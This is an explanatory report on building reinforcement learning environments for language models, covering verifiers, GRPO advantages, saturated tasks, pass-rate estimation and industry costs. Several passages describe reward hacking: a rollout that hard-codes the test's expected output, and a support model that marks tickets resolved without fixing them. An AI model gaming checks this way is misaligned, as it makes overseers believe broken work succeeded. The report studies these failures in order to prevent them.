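# Quality criteria for reinforcement learning environments: difficulty, sound rewards and expert checking

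## What a training environment is and what it must supply

In language model training, a reinforcement learning environment is software in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. Reinforcement learning makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, without requiring right answers for the model to copy. The current wave of such training began with OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, according to Barber and Denain, who studied the environment industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Laboratories have since extended the method to websites, spreadsheets, customer databases and other working software.

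Earlier stages of training could draw on text from the internet. Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that reinforcement learning has no comparable stock of material, so people or programs must build most of the tasks from scratch. This process can introduce defects into the tasks.

### The training loop

Training runs in rounds. The model receives a task, which consists of an instruction, a starting state and a means of scoring. It acts by running commands, editing files or clicking buttons, and it receives the result of each action before it takes the next. One complete attempt, with all its actions and results, is called a rollout. Language models generate text partly at random, so rollouts of the same task usually differ, and the trainer collects a group of them. *WebHarbor* (2026) trains a browsing model on copies of real websites for 100 rounds,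 with five rollouts per task.

A verifier, or grader, then gives each rollout a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The verifier may be a set of software tests, a database query that checks for the right record, or another language model that applies a written rubric. Finally, the trainer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on each rollout's advantage, a measure of how much better it scored than the others on the same task. The next round starts with the slightly changed model.

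The model in this loop is called the policy. For a task *x*, the policy defines a probability distribution over the rollouts the model might produce. The pass rate *p* is the probability that a rollout drawn from this distribution succeeds. Trainers can't observe *p* directly, so they run *n* rollouts, count the *k* that the verifier accepts, and estimate *p* as *k*/*n*. The pass rate depends on both the task and the model, so it shifts as training changes the model.

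The harness is the software that connects the model to the environment. It passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the output, enforces the step limit, resets the state before the next rollout and collects the result. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W instead uses "harness" to mean the entire simulated software system. Some builders use "environment" to mean a single container with one task in it, while others mean a collection of many. For Barber and Denain, the environment determines which actions are possible and what effects they have, while a task adds an instruction and a grader. By that definition, one copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has just one, because preparing another code repository takes little work.

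### The parts of a task, in one small example

For example, a small Python library might have a function, `median`, that sorts a list of numbers and returns the item at the middle position. This is correct for lists of odd length, but for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 the function returns 3 instead of 2.5, and one of the library's tests fails. A builder could turn this bug into a training task in the format of Harbor, a framework for running such tasks. Harbor's *Overview* describes a task as a directory of files, which for this bug might contain the following.

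| Part | Location | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | `instruction.md` | "`median` gives wrong results for some lists. Repair it." |
| Environment | `environment/` | A container (a small isolated computer system) with Python, a command line and the library, bug included |
| Reference solution | `solution/solve.sh` | A script that makes `median` average the two middle numbers when the list has even length |
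| Verifier | `tests/test.sh` | A script that runs the library's tests and writes 1 if all of them pass, otherwise 0 |

The reference solution is for the builder's use. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a system that generates environments automatically, forbids placing the solution or any hidden tests where the model could find them. With a reference solution the builder can show that the task is solvable and that the verifier accepts a solution. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical interfaces, puts the minimum condition in two equations. Let *E*₀ be the starting state, *E*\* the finished state that the reference reaches, and *R* the verifier:

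*R*(*E*₀) = 0 and *R*(*E*\*) = 1.

The verifier must give the untouched library no reward and the repaired library full reward. *SkillsBench* (2026) accepts a task only if the reference solution passes the verifier every time, which also screens out tests that succeed by luck. Kourabi and Patel describe a more detailed check for coding tasks, used by the automated pipeline SWE-rebench. At least one test must fail before the fix, all the failing tests must pass after it, and every test that passed before must still pass. This and other filters reduced about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub to 21,336 tasks, less than 5 percent.

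Suppose a model makes eight rollouts of the `median` task. Three fix the bug by averaging the two middle numbers, and four leave it in place. The last opens the failing test, reads the list in it, and adds a line that returns 2.5 whenever the input is 1, 2, 3, 4. All tests pass and the verifier gives a reward of 1, but the function still fails on most other lists of even length. This is a false positive, a verifier's acceptance of a wrong attempt. The measured pass rate is 4/8 but the true rate is 3/8, and training reinforces the hard-coded answer as strongly as each of the three repairs.

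A false negative occurs when a verifier rejects a correct attempt. Suppose the reference solution adds a helper function named `middle_pair`, and the test script calls it by name although the instruction never mentions it. A model that correctly repairs `median` without that helper earns 0. Both of *UI-Mate*'s equations still hold for this defective verifier, since the reference passes. *Envs-FORGE* therefore treats a passing reference as proof only of internal consistency, and *UI-Mate* adds a separate stage to test whether the verifier captures the instruction. Counting errors of either kind requires attempts whose correctness is already known. *VerifierBench* (2026), which studies verifiers written by language models, uses such attempts. Each test case is a candidate solution with a pass or fail label that is hidden from the verifier.

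### Training use and benchmark use

The same files can serve as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that measures models without changing them. *PhoneWorld* (2026), which simulates phone apps, uses a single verdict of success or failure to evaluate models, to select successful rollouts for other models to imitate, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain heard of the same three uses from people in the industry. One startup employee estimated that demand for training was perhaps 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarking.

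The damage a flaw does depends on how the environment is used. In a benchmark, it makes scores inaccurate. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of bug repairs from real projects, and Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent of 138 examined tasks had substantive problems. These flaws made the scores misleading but did not change the models tested, and anyone who knows which tasks are faulty can exclude them and recalculate the scores.

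When an environment is used for training, its grading errors affect the model's weights. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, explains that there is no fixed dataset to clean beforehand, because the model produces its own training data by acting in the environment. A recurring defect therefore keeps producing misleading examples. In one of Auriel W's examples, a simulated customer database returns records that are minutes out of date. The model acts sensibly on what it sees but loses reward for it, and gradually learns to send marketing emails and leave the sales records alone. In another, a customer-support model earns reward whenever a ticket changes from "open" to "resolved", so it learns to mark tickets resolved without solving the customer's problem. These are a practitioner's illustrations, without measurements, but the mechanism follows from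 how training works, because the reward is the training process's only measure of success.

Training also needs far more tasks. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* argues that a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks are enough to measure a model but nowhere near enough to train one. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for its V3.2 model. Builders can hardly inspect that many tasks as closely as the few hundred in a benchmark, so each training task gets less scrutiny, even though flaws do more harm in training.

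### Who builds environments and what they cost

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from environment startups, leading laboratories and newer model developers, nine in calls and nine by text or email. Four more people checked the findings without adding to them. The interviewees are anonymous and many sell the product they describe, so their figures are closer to informed industry opinion than to survey data. Ranges given by several interviewees deserve more trust than a figure quoted by only one.

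Specialized startups build many of the environments. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 such startups, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Older suppliers such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labeled data, now offer environments too. The laboratories also have their own teams to build environments, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Software companies are natural partners for environments based on their products.

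Several interviewees put the price of a task at roughly 200 to 2,000 dollars, or in rare cases 20,000 for complex software engineering. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a website copy at about 20,000 dollars, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around 300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like the messaging program Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. In *The Training Grounds*, Lee (2026) cites a cost of about 4 dollars per automatically generated environment and argues that the bottleneck is now the quality of the verifier rather than cost.

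Barber and Denain compare the task price with about 2,400 dollars of computing spent on each task in training. That number comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, where it is a forecast for the following year. They assumed 64 rollouts per task, 500,000 tokens (word fragments) per rollout and a price of 15 dollars per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × 15 / 1,000,000 = 480 dollars per training run.

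Using the same task five times across different runs brings the total to 2,400 dollars. With rollouts of 100,000 tokens, the length reported when the forecast was written, the total is 480 dollars. Both totals use the price customers paid for Grok 4 tokens, so they measure what the computing time could have earned, which may be well above what it cost. A comment by jsd on the AI Alignment Forum quotes a lower estimate of 10 to 1,000 dollars for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to 1 dollar each. Most of the gap comes from the price of a rollout, which is 7.50 dollars in the forecast.

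Erdil and colleagues conclude that a laboratory that buys cheap tasks wastes more money on computing than it saves on the tasks. Their company, Mechanize, sells carefully built tasks, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The argument would fail at the bottom of the rival cost range, where training on a task costs 10 dollars. It holds for long tasks that a laboratory reuses often, and rollouts have been getting longer.

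Newer reports cover the size of the market more than the price of a task. An executive of the data company Scale AI said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Bespoke Labs, a specialist builder, raised 40 million dollars in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In the same month, Mercor bought the startup Deeptune and put its own annual recurring revenue at 2 billion dollars (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). By November, investors valued Mercor at 20 billion dollars (PYMNTS, 2026, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*).

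The share of this money that pays for environments is uncertain. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about 500 million dollars a year with American data companies, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this sum covers data labeling in general. Estimates for Anthropic differ by more than a factor of ten. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that the company had discussed spending over 1 billion dollars on environments within a year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by Wing VC, an investor in Bespoke Labs, puts Anthropic's annual spending in the tens of millions and expects it to grow three to five times into 2026. Even the larger sum is small beside the 8.95 billion dollars that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most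 of its compute goes to R&D*.

Buyers have grown choosier. Huxiu describes Chinese laboratories that calculate the return on purchased data, train with and without it to measure its effect, and blacklist suppliers whose data is very poor. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* relays reports that Chinese laboratories buy the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought, because those are known to be good.

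### Four questions about a task

Whether a task is good enough to train on comes down to four questions, and the `median` repair can illustrate each.

A model can't learn from this task if all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, because the trainer then has no better attempt to prefer over a worse one. Whether a task is useful therefore depends on the model. A leading model of 2026 would learn nothing from a beginner's bug like this one, and ChinaTalk observes that environments in general lose value as models improve.

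In a training environment, a score of 0 should indicate a missing skill. If the container lacks Python, or the tests require a helper function that the instruction never mentions, the 0 comes from the builder's mistake. *WebHarbor* has a judge that separates the two cases. It can return "agent failed" or "task error", and it uses "task error" only for a concrete defect that makes the task impossible.

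One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." In the rollout where the model wrote 2.5 into the code for one particular list, it earned full reward for a function that was still broken. This is called reward hacking, and the interviewees consistently ranked resistance to it above every other mark of quality.

Someone competent in the subject must check a training environment. Any programmer can confirm the median of four numbers, but checking a tax return or a treatment plan takes an accountant or a doctor. Kourabi and Patel describe how laboratories hire such experts through contracting firms to design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify the rewards. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are not especially hard to find, but that it is hard to manage them and control the quality of their work, including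 making sure that they don't hand it to a language model.

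## Why tasks that are always or never solved teach nothing

A model can learn from a task only if its attempts differ in reward. The headroom of a task for a given model is the gap between the highest average reward that any policy could earn on it and the average reward that the model currently earns. For a solvable task with rewards of 0 and 1, the highest average is 1 and the model's average is its pass rate *p*, so the headroom is 1 − *p*. A task is saturated for a model when *p* is so close to 1 that nearly every rollout earns full reward. The `median` repair may be saturated for a leading model but have a headroom of 0.9 for a small one.

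Researchers use "saturated" in two slightly different ways. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a problem whose true pass rate under a given policy is close to 1. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a group of rollouts that all received the maximum reward. The second meaning is looser, because every rollout in a group can succeed by luck even when the true pass rate is not close to 1.

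Headroom alone does not make a task useful. A solvable task that a model never solves has a headroom of 1, the largest possible, but the model learns nothing from it because of how trainers compute the advantage.

### The group-relative advantage

Many trainers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a variant of it. For each task, GRPO collects a group of *G* rollouts and gives rollout *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage

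*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / std,

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the actions in a rollout more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

Suppose one of eight rollouts succeeds. The mean is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The success gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38. In the `median` example, where the verifier accepted four of eight rollouts, each accepted rollout gets +1 and each rejected one gets −1.

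If all eight rollouts succeed, every reward equals the mean of 1, so the numerator is 0 for each rollout. The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are therefore 0, and the rewards leave the weights unchanged, as they do when all eight rollouts fail.

### Why a different baseline does not help

The group mean is one choice of baseline, the value that the trainer subtracts from each reward. With a fixed baseline of 0.5, each success in the group of eight would have an advantage of +0.5 before any scaling, instead of zero.

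A short derivation shows why this fails. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the policy produces rollout *y*, and let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. For any baseline *b* that does not depend on the rollout, the expected update is

E[(*r*(*y*) − *b*) ∇ log π(*y*)].

If every rollout that the policy can produce earns the same reward *c*, this becomes

(*c* − *b*) Σ π(*y*) ∇ log π(*y*) = (*c* − *b*) ∇ Σ π(*y*) = (*c* − *b*) ∇ 1 = 0.

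The probabilities of all rollouts sum to 1 for any weights, so no change to the weights can make every rollout more probable. With the baseline of 0.5, individual rollouts would still push the weights, but the pushes would cancel on average and add only noise.

Language models give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so real tasks approach this limit without quite reaching it. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved what happens on the way. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward for one task, the length of the expected gradient is at most

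6 *L* γ σ^(2/3),

where *L* is the output length in tokens and γ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to its weights. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a model that fails almost uniformly is as stuck as one that succeeds almost uniformly. A similar bound holds for PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with an expected reward instead of a group mean. Optimizers that rescale the gradient don't help either, because they rescale the whole batch and leave each task's share of it as small as before.

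Razin and colleagues also looked for the effect in seven text datasets. In three of them, many inputs had low rewards that hardly varied, and reinforcement learning barely raised those rewards. The models were GPT-2 and T5, which are tiny by current standards, but the proof does not depend on model size.

### How often a group contains both outcomes

If the rollouts are independent, all *G* succeed with probability *p*^*G* and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. The chance of a mixed group, which contains at least one success and one failure, is therefore

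1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

| Pass rate *p* | *G* = 8 | *G* = 16 | *G* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 0.10 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.70 | 94% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 15% | 47% |

Sampling more rollouts per group makes hard tasks usable, so some of Barber and Denain's interviewees ask for only one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. No group size helps if the model's solve rate on a task is exactly 0 or 1.

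In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44 percent of the problems would produce a uniform group. Drawing groups directly from the recorded rollouts gave 43 percent, so assuming independence introduces little error here. With groups of 64, the share would still be 17 percent.

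The share of uniform groups also changes during training. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that these groups made up roughly 30 to 99 percent of each batch in two training runs. They are most common at the beginning, when the model fails at many tasks, and near the end, when it has mastered many. Some kinds of tasks also produce more of them than others, as *EP-GRPO* (2026) notes from earlier work. A trainer who mixes equal numbers of coding and spreadsheet tasks may therefore, in effect, train mostly on one kind.

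Small prompt sets quickly run out of useful prompts. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO showed no learning on 30 prompts but did learn after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. The small run returned to each prompt about 80 times, so for many prompts, all the attempts in a group probably came to receive the same reward. This would explain the result, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group with equal rewards, but the researchers did not record how many groups were like this.

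The rewards alone don't show why every attempt in a group got the same result. Eight failures can come from a broken task, and eight passes can come from a model that has learned to exploit the verifier.

### Reward variance and the weight of each task

When the reward is either 0 or 1, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), the pass rate multiplied by the headroom. The variance is 0 at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at *p* = 0.5.

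Bay and Yearick show that this quantity sets the size of the update as well as its existence. Suppose *k* of the *G* rollouts succeed. The GRPO update for the task then equals

σ × (average direction of the successes − average direction of the failures), with σ = √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*.

A rollout's "direction" is the change in weights that would make it more likely. For eight rollouts, σ is 0.5 when four succeed and 0.331 when one does. If the difference in directions is equally large, one success moves the weights about two-thirds as far as four. The identity applies to the first update after sampling and doesn't include GRPO's limits on large changes.

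Dividing by the standard deviation gives very hard and very easy tasks more weight relative to the rest. The update scales with σ with the division and with σ² without it, as in the variant Dr. GRPO. In large groups, a task with a pass rate of 0.05 has 44 percent of the weight of a task at 0.5 with the division and 19 percent without it. On Big-Math, the division would raise the share of the total update that goes to problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent, because in many groups at these extremes all attempts pass or all fail.

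Group size matters for the same reason. Bay and Yearick calculate that a task with a pass rate of 0.5 needs 11 rollouts to get 95 percent of the update that a very large group would give, while a task with a pass rate of 0.05 needs 69. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when the pass rate *p* is very low and group size is fixed, the signal shrinks in proportion to *p*.

Researchers disagree about whether hard tasks should get extra weight. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that giving more weight to tasks with few or no successes is particularly useful when training from scratch. But a rare success may be an accident, and GRPO gives it the largest advantage. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained small mathematics models on one problem at a time. Problems that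 the model had failed eight times out of eight improved its performance in some runs and sharply reduced it in others. In one case the model answered a geometry problem with only the number 40, which was correct, and earned full reward without any reasoning. In the same paper, training on whole groups of problems produced the largest gains when the problems were of medium difficulty, smaller but steady gains when they were easy, and the smallest gains when they were hardest.

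### Filtering out uniform groups, and what it costs

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced the best-known remedy, dynamic sampling. The trainer generates groups for more tasks than it needs, discards every group in which all rollouts are right or all are wrong, and continues until the batch is full. This keeps the number of useful tasks per update constant. Without this filter, those groups would take up places in the batch and make its gradient smaller and noisier.

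In *DAPO*'s experiment, the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50 when dynamic sampling was added to several other changes. The model generated more rollouts, but total training time hardly changed. The system ran all rollouts in parallel and waited for the longest, so extra short ones added little time, and the model also needed fewer updates.

Discarding uniform groups is a bigger problem when rollouts are the scarce resource. If 44 percent of groups are uniform, as on Big-Math, a trainer must generate about 1.8 groups for each one it keeps. Bay and Yearick measured a factor of 3.5 in their simulation, and Le and colleagues needed roughly three to five times as many rollouts to make the same number of updates. Some versions of dynamic sampling keep trying one task until they get both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that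 this takes an expected 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 rollouts, which is 3 at a pass rate of 0.5, 50 at 0.02 and 100 at 0.99. Under Erdil and colleagues' forecast for long tasks, each discarded group of 64 rollouts would waste 480 dollars.

In Le and colleagues' comparison using an 8-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling scored 27.1 percent on AIME 2024 and plain GRPO scored 28.3 percent with equal numbers of updates. With equal numbers of rollouts, dynamic sampling fell to 12.1 percent. *Knapsack RL* (2025) reported a more favorable test, in which dynamic sampling improved the score from 45.2 to 46.2 points. The 8-point gain in *DAPO* therefore does not reliably predict how much filtering will help elsewhere, especially in environments where each rollout takes many tool calls.

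Filtering also can't create successes on tasks the model never solves. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) tested a model trained with dynamic sampling by giving it 16 attempts at each of 1,024 very hard visual Sudoku puzzles. All 16 attempts failed on 99.7 percent of the puzzles, so dynamic sampling would have discarded those groups of attempts. For a model trained on a curriculum that adapted to its ability, all attempts had the same result on 54.7 percent of the puzzles.

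Other methods are designed to waste fewer rollouts. *Act Only When It Pays* found that tasks with uniform groups in one pass through the data tend to have them again in the next, so a trainer can skip many of them before generating any rollouts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding uniform groups narrows training to tasks of middling difficulty, and instead generates more rollouts for the hard ones. *Knapsack RL* also moves rollouts between tasks, which worked better in its tests than dynamic sampling.

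### Eight out of eight is not certainty

The derivation above applies to tasks on which every possible rollout earns the same reward. A group in which every rollout succeeds doesn't prove that the task is always solved. A task with a pass rate of 0.9 produces eight successes out of eight in 43 percent of groups, and a task with a pass rate of 0.69 still does so in 5 percent. Likewise, a task with a pass rate of 0.31 produces eight failures out of eight in 5 percent of groups. Even 128 successes out of 128 are consistent with a failure rate of about 2 percent.

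To test how much a model can still learn from tasks it already solves, Yang and colleagues trained a model only on about 4,300 mathematics problems that it had solved eight times out of eight. Plain GRPO raised the average over eight benchmarks from 28.15 to 28.93 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 35.76 to 38.74 for one with 4 billion. The larger gain is less solid than it looks because it came from two AIME competitions, where the score rose by 12 and 14 points, while the score on a graduate-level science test fell by almost 8.

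Kim and colleagues found practically no gain from ordinary training on problems that were almost always solved. They ran 128 rollouts on each of 7,500 mathematics problems and chose the 2,147 with between one and seven failures. Training on these raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks from 40.6 to 40.7 percent.

That training still included some failures, since 39 percent of groups of 16 contain at least one at a pass rate of 0.97. But it used Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, so a task with that pass rate has only about 12 percent of the weight of a task at 0.5. With the division, it would have about a third of that task's weight in large groups. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies, although their models also differed.

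### Rewards finer than pass and fail

A model can earn the maximum reward on a task under one scoring rule and still have room to improve under another. If a verifier also scores speed, length or the share of tests passed, eight correct rollouts may earn eight different rewards. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) analyzes this effect for a reward that combines accuracy with diversity of reasoning. When all rollouts in a group have the same accuracy, their diversity scores still vary, so the advantages are no longer zero.

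Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a tiny speed bonus has almost no effect while a model is still learning a task, but fully determines the advantages once the task is saturated. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct and the fastest gets a bonus of 0.01, so one reward is 1.01 and the other seven are 1. The standard deviation shrinks along with the bonus, and the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38, exactly as if only one rollout had solved the task. In a group with real failures, the same bonus would change the advantage by only a few hundredths.

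Trainers can prevent this by filtering on correctness alone. *DAPO* penalizes very long answers, but its filter counts only right and wrong answers, so it discards an all-correct group even if their penalties differ.

A group whose rewards are all the same can still change the weights if the training objective includes more than the verifier's reward. The original form of GRPO adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* selected problems whose rewards did not vary over 512 rollouts and found that this penalty dominated the update. The penalty pulls the model back toward the reference model and contains no information about the task. *DAPO* leaves the penalty out.

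### Methods that draw signal from uniform groups

Equal rewards give these methods nothing to compare, so they must get information from elsewhere. For saturated tasks, one approach is to add the missing failures. Yang and colleagues had the model itself write incorrect solutions and put two of them into each group of eight. They compared this with several alternatives on the same saturated problems. The table shows averages over eight benchmarks.

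| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Plain GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Two deliberately wrong rollouts per group | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Extra score from a reward model | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| More random sampling (higher temperature) | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Extra reward for diverse reasoning | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Two imaginary zero rewards per group | 29.15 | 32.90 |

The control in the last row adds two zeros to the list of rewards, which gives all eight correct rollouts the same positive advantage without adding new attempts. The larger model then did worse than it had with no training, so a nonzero advantage is not enough. Variation alone is not enough either, since the diversity reward lowered both scores compared with plain GRPO. The wrong solutions helped because they gave the correct ones a relevant contrast.

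Kim and colleagues make the task itself harder by taking a rare failed attempt, cutting it off partway, and having the model continue from there. They choose the cut so that about half of the continuations succeed. This raised the average score from 40.6 to 44.5 percent, slightly more than the 44.0 percent from training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty. A second round with fresh failures raised the average to 45.0 percent. Collecting rare failures took 128 rollouts per problem, and the trained model benefited less from good beginnings. Supplying the first 30 percent of a correct solution raised its accuracy by 12 points, compared with 20 for the original model. The evidence comes from one small model and only from mathematics.

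RL-ZVP, a method by Le and colleagues, replaces the comparison within the group with a positive advantage for every token when all answers are correct and a penalty when all are wrong. Where the model was more undecided about a token, as measured by entropy, the advantage is larger and the penalty smaller. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was higher than with GRPO by 2.84 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.15 points for an 8-billion one, and the largest single gain was 8.61 points. These results are compatible with the zero-gradient argument, because most tasks that produced all-correct or all-wrong groups presumably had pass rates strictly between 0 and 1. Reinforcing eight successes on such a task still favors success over the failures that the sample happened to miss.

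When every attempt at a task fails, the usual remedy is to use information from outside the group. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one failed rollout with an earlier correct answer to the same task, if one exists. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* gives the model a written rationale and lets it try again, which it proves is more likely to produce a success than the same number of ordinary attempts if and only if the rationale raises the chance of success per attempt. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) ranks the failures by how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity in known correct attempts.

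Raising the sampling temperature takes fewer resources, but the results conflict. It lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score in Yang and colleagues' comparison, whereas *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports better average accuracy from adjusting the temperature to each task's history. All the gains reported here come from benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. Deliberately wrong rollouts or restarts from a failed attempt would be harder to arrange in an environment with files and databases, because the harness would also have to recreate the state left by earlier actions.

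### Other uses for saturated tasks

Training by imitation needs only one good rollout, not a contrast between attempts. Barber and Denain heard that this makes supervised training practical where good attempts are easy to produce but vary too little. Razin and colleagues found that supervised training can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1 percent of the inputs reached 96 percent of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them. However, imitation adds little where the model already succeeds. When Yang and colleagues trained their two models on a stronger model's solutions to the saturated problems, both models' average scores fell slightly.

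Saturated tasks can also reveal regressions, since training on new material may damage old skills. Occasional rollouts on a task the model used to solve 99 percent of the time will show whether it still does. If the pass rate has dropped to 70 percent, the share of groups of eight rollouts with both passes and failures rises from 8 to 94 percent, and the task can be used for training again.

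## How difficulty is measured, chosen and kept up

A builder who wants tasks that a model solves only some of the time must estimate each task's pass rate, decide which pass rates to accept, and repeat both steps as the model improves.

### Estimating a pass rate

If *k* of *n* independent rollouts succeed, *k*/*n* estimates the task's true pass rate *p*, with a standard error (the typical distance from *p*) of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Estimates near zero matter most, because builders often discard a task that no rollout solves. The last column of the table below gives the highest pass rate at which all *n* rollouts would still fail 5 percent of the time.

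| Rollouts | Standard error at *p* = 0.5 | Pass rate still compatible with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 53% |
| 8 | 0.18 | 31% |
| 32 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 128 | 0.04 | 2% |

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes an automated "task factory" that made 9,220 science tasks. The factory measured each task's difficulty by having an open model attempt it four times, and labeled 65 percent of the tasks hard, 31 percent medium and 4 percent easy. A model with a pass rate of 0.3 on a task will fail all four attempts 24 percent of the time, so individual labels are rough, although the shares still describe the set as a whole. Using 128 attempts per task would have taken about 1.2 million rollouts instead of 37,000.

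Running only a few rollouts per task also biases selection. A builder who keeps the lowest-scoring tasks will keep some that scored low by chance, so the selected tasks are easier on average than their scores suggest. A second round of rollouts on the selected tasks corrects for this.

A pass rate also depends on how many tokens the model may use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "reasoning effort" setting that controls this budget for Beam, Reflection's open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. A rollout that exhausts its budget earns nothing for correctness. Beam's score on the software benchmark DeepSWE rises with the setting, so a task that looks too hard at low effort may be suitable at high effort.

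Measured difficulty depends on the model's tools and harness. For its search questions, *K2-Horizon* requires that a strong model without a search tool fail all eight attempts, and that an agent with one succeed at least once in eight. Reflection found that time limits set for C++, a fast language, can make a programming problem impossible in Python. Some of its search questions depended on web pages that its search provider couldn't reach. Builders should therefore measure pass rates with the same budget, tools and limits that training will use.

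### Which pass rates builders accept

Two further projects set numerical targets. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) describes an Amazon system that generates environments for agents. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) introduces gpu-train-debug, a set of 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model diagnoses faults in AI training jobs.

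| Source | Accepted range | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Barber and Denain's interviewees | At least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts; retire near 70% | The model in training |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, general rule | Neither all or mostly zero rewards in a group, nor all or mostly full rewards | The model in training |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, web search | Strong model at least 12.5 points above weak model, or weak model at zero | Two models of different strength |
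| *K2-Horizon*, search | At least one success in eight, with the rate over the first four below a ceiling | An agent with a search tool |
| Noronha and colleagues | Success rate of 0.30 to 0.80 for each skill | The model that the tasks target |
| Sagtani and Garg | Mean reward of 0.60 to 0.75 over the whole set | A mid-tier model |

The interviewees' two minimums are not equivalent. A task with a pass rate of 2 percent has a 73 percent chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts, but a task with a pass rate of 0.5 percent still has a 27 percent chance. Either minimum also guards against impossible tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with no successes may be impossible, unless a second annotator has solved it without seeing the solution.

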